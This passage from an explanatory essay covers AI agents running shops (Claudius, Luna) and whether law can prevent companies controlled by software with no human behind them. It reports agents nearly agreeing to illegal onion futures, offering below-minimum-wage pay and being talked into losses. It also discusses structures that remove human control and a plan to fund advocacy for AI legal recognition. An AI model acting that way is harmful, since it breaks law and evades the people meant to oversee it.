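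Later simulations use larger businesses. RetailBench covers 180 days at a supermarket, and MerchantBench covers a year of online selling. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the agent can run up to four online stores that share a warehouse, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a similar benchmark. Scores in these tests depend mainly on how much money the agent accumulates, so a high score wouldn't show that it had treated people well or would obey the law. The tests also leave out the physical work and unpredictable customers of a real shop.

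In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company that Petersson co-founded, had an AI agent run a real shop. In the first phase, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

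Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools for research and record-keeping, and a second agent acting as chief executive. The business grew to four machines in three cities, and few weeks still had a negative profit margin. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. The chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled.

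Humans still delivered goods, stocked shelves and helped the agents out of awkward situations with customers, and Claudius had to check with a human before making any purchase. When an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered somebody a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic traces many of the problems to the models' training to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. That behavior is almost the opposite of the ruthlessness LoPucki feared, but a company with no humans could still have broken the law.

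Andon Labs went further in 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

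By August the store had made sales but no profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted an SFGate reporter who found that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. A clerk told another publication that it was "almost like I'm running the store". One shop with odd merchandise is a small sample, and a stronger model might do better.

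The store's first dismissal shows how much of the management humans still did. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. According to Stan, Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

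Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the original premise as a business run "with no human input". None of these trials came close to that, and none would count as an algorithmic entity under LoPucki's definition. Legally, Andon Labs acted as Bayern's willing collaborator, signing the lease and employing the workers. The trials support Bayern's claim that software can do a great deal under such an arrangement. The collaborator also caught mistakes, which would be harder in a company that no human controlled.

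Andon Labs is now offering the arrangement to others. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a system that lets people hand a business over to agents with access to email, a phone, a browser and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waitlist.

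## Whether governments can prevent or detect software-run companies

LoPucki thinks governments will mostly fail to prevent or detect software-run companies. *Algorithmic Entities* describes three obstacles: an algorithm can control nearly any kind of company, a company can switch from one government's law to another's, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. The first obstacle comes mostly from how statutes are worded, while the other two depend more on what governments choose to do.

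### Almost any kind of company

Bayern thought it "impossible to create an autonomous corporation" because a corporation needs human directors. Delaware's statute puts a board in charge of every corporation unless the statute or the corporation's founding certificate provides otherwise. LoPucki tested Bayern's claim in 2016 by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provides for management by BA 230 LLC instead of a board. Delaware granted the charter and later accepted an annual tax report that named no director. In August 2017, the state's website still listed the corporation in good standing.

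This shows that such a company can register and stay registered. It doesn't show that a court would uphold the arrangement, because a filing office mostly checks that the paperwork is complete and the fee paid. LoPucki acknowledges that Delaware law requires the annual report to name at least one director, who must be human, but he doesn't explain how this applies to a corporation without a board. He also relies on several scholars who read the statute as he does, which is better evidence than the filing. BA 230 still had a human founder who sent in its tax reports, so it tested only the need for human directors.

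LoPucki also describes a pair of Delaware corporations with no human owner, in which each manages the other. The statute permits a corporation to issue stock but doesn't require it, so the parent can own all the subsidiary's shares and issue none of its own. This would get around Bayern's point that a corporation needs shareholders. It looks less legally secure than a pair of LLCs, because a few courts have treated founders as the owners of a corporation that never issued stock. Partnerships are simpler, since all the partners can be companies.

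Requiring a human director might not help much. Nominee directors sit on boards for a fee and follow instructions. The *Guardian* found two people who were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. The law obliges nominee directors to act in the company's interest, but they usually obey a shareholder who can dismiss them at any time.

LoPucki makes one exception, for companies whose shares trade publicly. American law requires anyone who controls more than 5% of such a company to disclose it, and a controlling shareholder with no human behind it would attract investigators. He concludes that a program could hide its control of a public company only by committing securities fraud. This suggests that disclosure rules can work when a regulator enforces them.

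Other countries are less accommodating than the United States. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions and chose the company form in each that would best suit an algorithm. None allowed a company without members, though he found that all eight let another company be the member. Five required the company to act through human representatives, and the United Kingdom required one human director. The table follows his order, from most to least receptive, and gives the law as he found it.

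| Jurisdiction and form | Ban on circular ownership | Humans required |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | No | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Weak | None |
| United Kingdom company | Yes | One director |
| China LLC | No | One director, one supervisor |
| Germany GmbH | No | One director |
| Japan LLC | No | One representative |
| India limited liability partnership | No | Two designated partners |
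| Switzerland LLC | Yes | One managing director |

LoPucki regards these humans, except those in Switzerland and China, as agents whom an algorithm could hire and instruct. But India's designated partners are personally liable for penalties when their partnership breaks the partnership act's rules, such as those on filings. A legislature could widen this narrow liability, which would partly answer LoPucki's worry about deterrence.

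Bayern and colleagues studied three of the same countries in 2017 and took the human requirements more seriously. A Swiss board has duties it can't delegate, and a director who leaves every decision to a program may be liable for them as if he had made them himself. A Swiss foundation might suit a software-run company because it never has members, but it needs a purpose that benefits someone, the authorities expect at least three human trustees, and a government body supervises it permanently.

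In the United Kingdom, they found that a limited liability partnership would be a better vehicle than the company in LoPucki's table, because it needs no board and both of its members can be companies. If the two members left at the same moment, no rule would end the partnership automatically. But it probably wouldn't last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for failing to file accounts, which no member would remain to sign.

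Bayern and colleagues state that the sole member of a GmbH, the German counterpart of the LLC, must be human, but LoPucki finds that it can be a company. LoPucki's reading fits ordinary practice, since many GmbHs are subsidiaries of other companies. Both studies find that the American LLC is more flexible than any company form in the other countries they examined. A foreign government that wants humans in its companies therefore has more reason to worry about companies formed elsewhere, since its own law needs less change.

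### Moving to friendlier law

Governments earn fees from registering companies, and they compete for the business. In 1993 the Yale law professor Roberta Romano called this charter competition the "genius of American corporate law" because it pushes states to write law that investors like. LoPucki thinks it pushes them to write no restrictions at all, since companies choose their own regulator and most prefer not to be regulated.

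Where a company is formed matters because of the internal affairs doctrine, which LoPucki argues covers more than internal affairs. In practice, the law of the place of formation also determines who may form a company, what the founders must disclose and how far humans must take part. These rules determine whether a company run by an algorithm can exist, even though such a company has hardly any internal affairs.

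Suppose the storage broker's home state bans algorithmic control. The broker could sell its business to a new company formed elsewhere, merge into a foreign company or, where both governments allow it, convert into one. Its servers and customers could stay where they were. Six of the eight jurisdictions LoPucki examined offered at least one such route both in and out, while China and Japan offered none. He concludes that a ban would have little effect until nearly every jurisdiction adopted it.

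Some governments apply their own company law to foreign companies based in their territory. California has such a rule, and several European countries have traditionally required a business to incorporate where its head office is. The European Court of Justice weakened the European requirement in 1999, when it held that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain. LoPucki adds that California's rule mainly governs dealings among shareholders, directors and officers, which hardly matter when an algorithm decides everything.

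LoPucki's claim that charter competition makes regulation "virtually impossible" goes too far. He accepts that a government can seize property within its borders and require companies to obey its rules if they do business there. Governments have mostly chosen not to use these powers to regulate how foreign companies are run. The government of a large market could require every company that trades there to name a human controller, wherever the company was formed. Enforcing this against an online broker with no local property would be hard, but a company that wanted to own houses or rent shops would have to comply or risk losing them.

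Foreign courts might also refuse to cooperate. In *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the 2017 study, Burri considers it unclear how far other countries would tolerate an American LLC used this way. He expects challenges both where people form such companies and where the companies have effects.

### Finding out who is in control

To enforce a ban, officials must also know which companies are breaking it. LoPucki thinks the best method is to make every company name its beneficial owners, which governments already recommend to combat money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets these standards, defines a beneficial owner as a human being, so a software-run company would have to report that it had none or name false ones. Investigators could then question the people named, and LoPucki cites reports that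 front men usually confess when the police arrive.

When he wrote, probably no American state collected this information. Delaware asked companies to name the person who filed the papers, a registered agent to receive lawsuits and a human contact for that agent, but none of them had to know who owned the company.

The political scientist J.C. Sharman tested how well agents who form companies check their clients' identities. In the first test, Sharman emailed 54 agents in 22 countries, posing as an international consultant who wanted a company and a bank account. Of the 45 who gave usable replies, 28 required certified proof of identity and 17 did not. Only two of the 17 were also willing to supply an anonymous bank account, and Sharman noted that later changes in the law might have ended both offers.

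In a second, much larger test, Sharman and other researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 agents in 181 countries. Almost half of the agents did not ask for government-issued photo identification, and 22% asked for no identity document at all. American agents had the worst record in the world on one version of this identification standard, and Delaware's had the worst in the country.

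These are good tests of anonymity because the agents believed they were dealing with real customers. Even a high refusal rate offers little protection, since a founder who wants to hide needs only one agent to agree, or can deal with the state directly. But the tests involved human customers, so they are weaker evidence about whether a program could keep a company running unnoticed for years. The first test also suggests that banks were harder to get past than company registries. If a company needs a bank account, the bank may be the better place to check whether a human is behind it.

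### Four reforms and one easy amendment

LoPucki thinks that preventing or controlling algorithmic entities would take four changes in the law:

1. Governments would regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers had installed them.
2. They would prohibit algorithms from controlling companies.
3. They would make every company reveal its beneficial owners.
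4. They would revise treaties so that authorities could trace money across borders automatically and in real time.

LoPucki doubts that governments could make these changes soon enough to prevent a catastrophe. Many people besides the founders of software-run companies would oppose ending anonymity, because it would also expose bribery and tax evasion. Existing software-run companies might spend money on politics to defend themselves and argue that a ban violates constitutional protections for companies or for interstate commerce.

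Bayern wrote in 2015 that legislatures that dislike the idea of memberless companies "can easily amend the LLC acts to prevent it." LoPucki objects that Bayern never explained what the amendment would say, and that founders would register their companies with another government instead.

The first half of that objection is weak. A state could stop the zero-member LLC by adding the 90-day rule to the list of rules that an operating agreement can't change. Stopping the cross-owned pair would require a broader provision, perhaps that every chain of ownership must end with a human, but British and Swiss law already restrict circular ownership. The second half is much stronger, because states may not all adopt the amendment even if it is easy to draft.

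### What legislatures have done

LoPucki judged that compulsory disclosure of owners was "not a presently viable reform" in the United States. He cited an estimate that a 2016 bill had a 1% chance of passing, and a 2017 successor had made little progress. Under the modest 2017 bill, states would have collected owners' names, addresses and a passport or license number without having to verify them, and only law enforcement could have seen the information.

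Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act at the start of 2021. It went further than the 2017 bill in one respect, by requiring companies to report their owners to a federal database instead of to the states competing for their fees. This seriously weakened LoPucki's case for pessimism, because a national rule removes the advantage of moving from Delaware to Nevada.

Then, in March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the reporting requirement. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Treasury guidance that still contained the exemption in January 2026, when certain foreign companies still had to report. The exemption covers the companies that Bayern's technique uses. A storage broker formed as a Delaware LLC would not have to report, but one formed in the Cayman Islands might if it registered to do business in an American state.

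LoPucki was wrong that Congress wouldn't act, but closer to right about how much would change. The reversal came from the federal government, whereas his theory would predict one from states competing for fees. The Treasury made the exemption by regulation, so a later administration could undo it more easily than it could undo a repeal.

In 2018, Vermont created a "blockchain-based" LLC, which can be governed wholly or partly through a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. Wyoming's 2021 law on decentralized autonomous organizations, groups run by rules written in software, allowed an LLC to describe itself as algorithmically managed. Competition among states for company charters would lead one to expect small states to offer new kinds of company. But both laws were written for companies that have members, so they support Bayern's second step, the agreement to follow a program,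 much more than the founder's departure.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. Neither law clearly affects Bayern's technique, which doesn't make the program a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is more relevant because it would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The property rule wouldn't apply, since the LLC owns the property. The rule on managers could apply, but a founder might argue that the program holds no office and that the company has merely agreed to act on its output. An Ohio court would also have to decide whether the rule applied to a company formed in Wyoming. A law aimed at the technique would have to regulate who can control a company, regardless of how it classified the software.

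### Two proposals from 2026

Some recent writers would rather give software a company form that involves humans. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Its owners would have to identify themselves, and a sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though existing exceptions to limited liability would still apply.

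The A-corp would act through a digital certificate. An AI manager holding the main key could give other programs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100, and a bank or supplier could check those permissions against a national registry. Any act carrying the certificate would count as the company's own, so it couldn't blame a rogue program. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make AI managers careful about which programs they trust, because a company that gives keys to the wrong programs would lose its money and then its computing power.

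A national registry would answer part of LoPucki's argument, because companies would have no friendlier state to move to. It wouldn't stop someone from using an ordinary LLC, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-run vehicle never chose to deal with it and a deceptive program can present false credentials. They want the law eventually to require AI systems that act in public to do so through A-corps. That requirement would bring back the owner disclosure that the Treasury has dropped for American companies, but the registry would still have to distinguish real owners from nominees.

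The other proposal is a trial that was still being developed when Brensing (2026) described it in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*. It would use two limited companies in Cyprus. An AI system would run the operating company day to day, making contracts and selling services. A holding company under a human's control would own the operating company, act as its director and keep the power to veto decisions or shut it down. Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, also plans secure logs of important decisions, quarterly public reports and yearly outside audits. Certain events, such as a crime or a security breach, would automatically suspend the AI's authority.

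Because a human could shut it down, this company would fall outside LoPucki's definition of an algorithmic entity. It resembles the AI-run shop in San Francisco, with more formal paperwork. It could show whether clients and regulators will deal with such a business, but not what happens after the humans leave. The plan for the profits is more contentious. Half would stay in the company, and half would pay for research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible legal recognition of artificial entities. LoPucki warned that software-run companies might one day pay to influence the laws that govern them, and this company's human founder would write that purpose into its articles.
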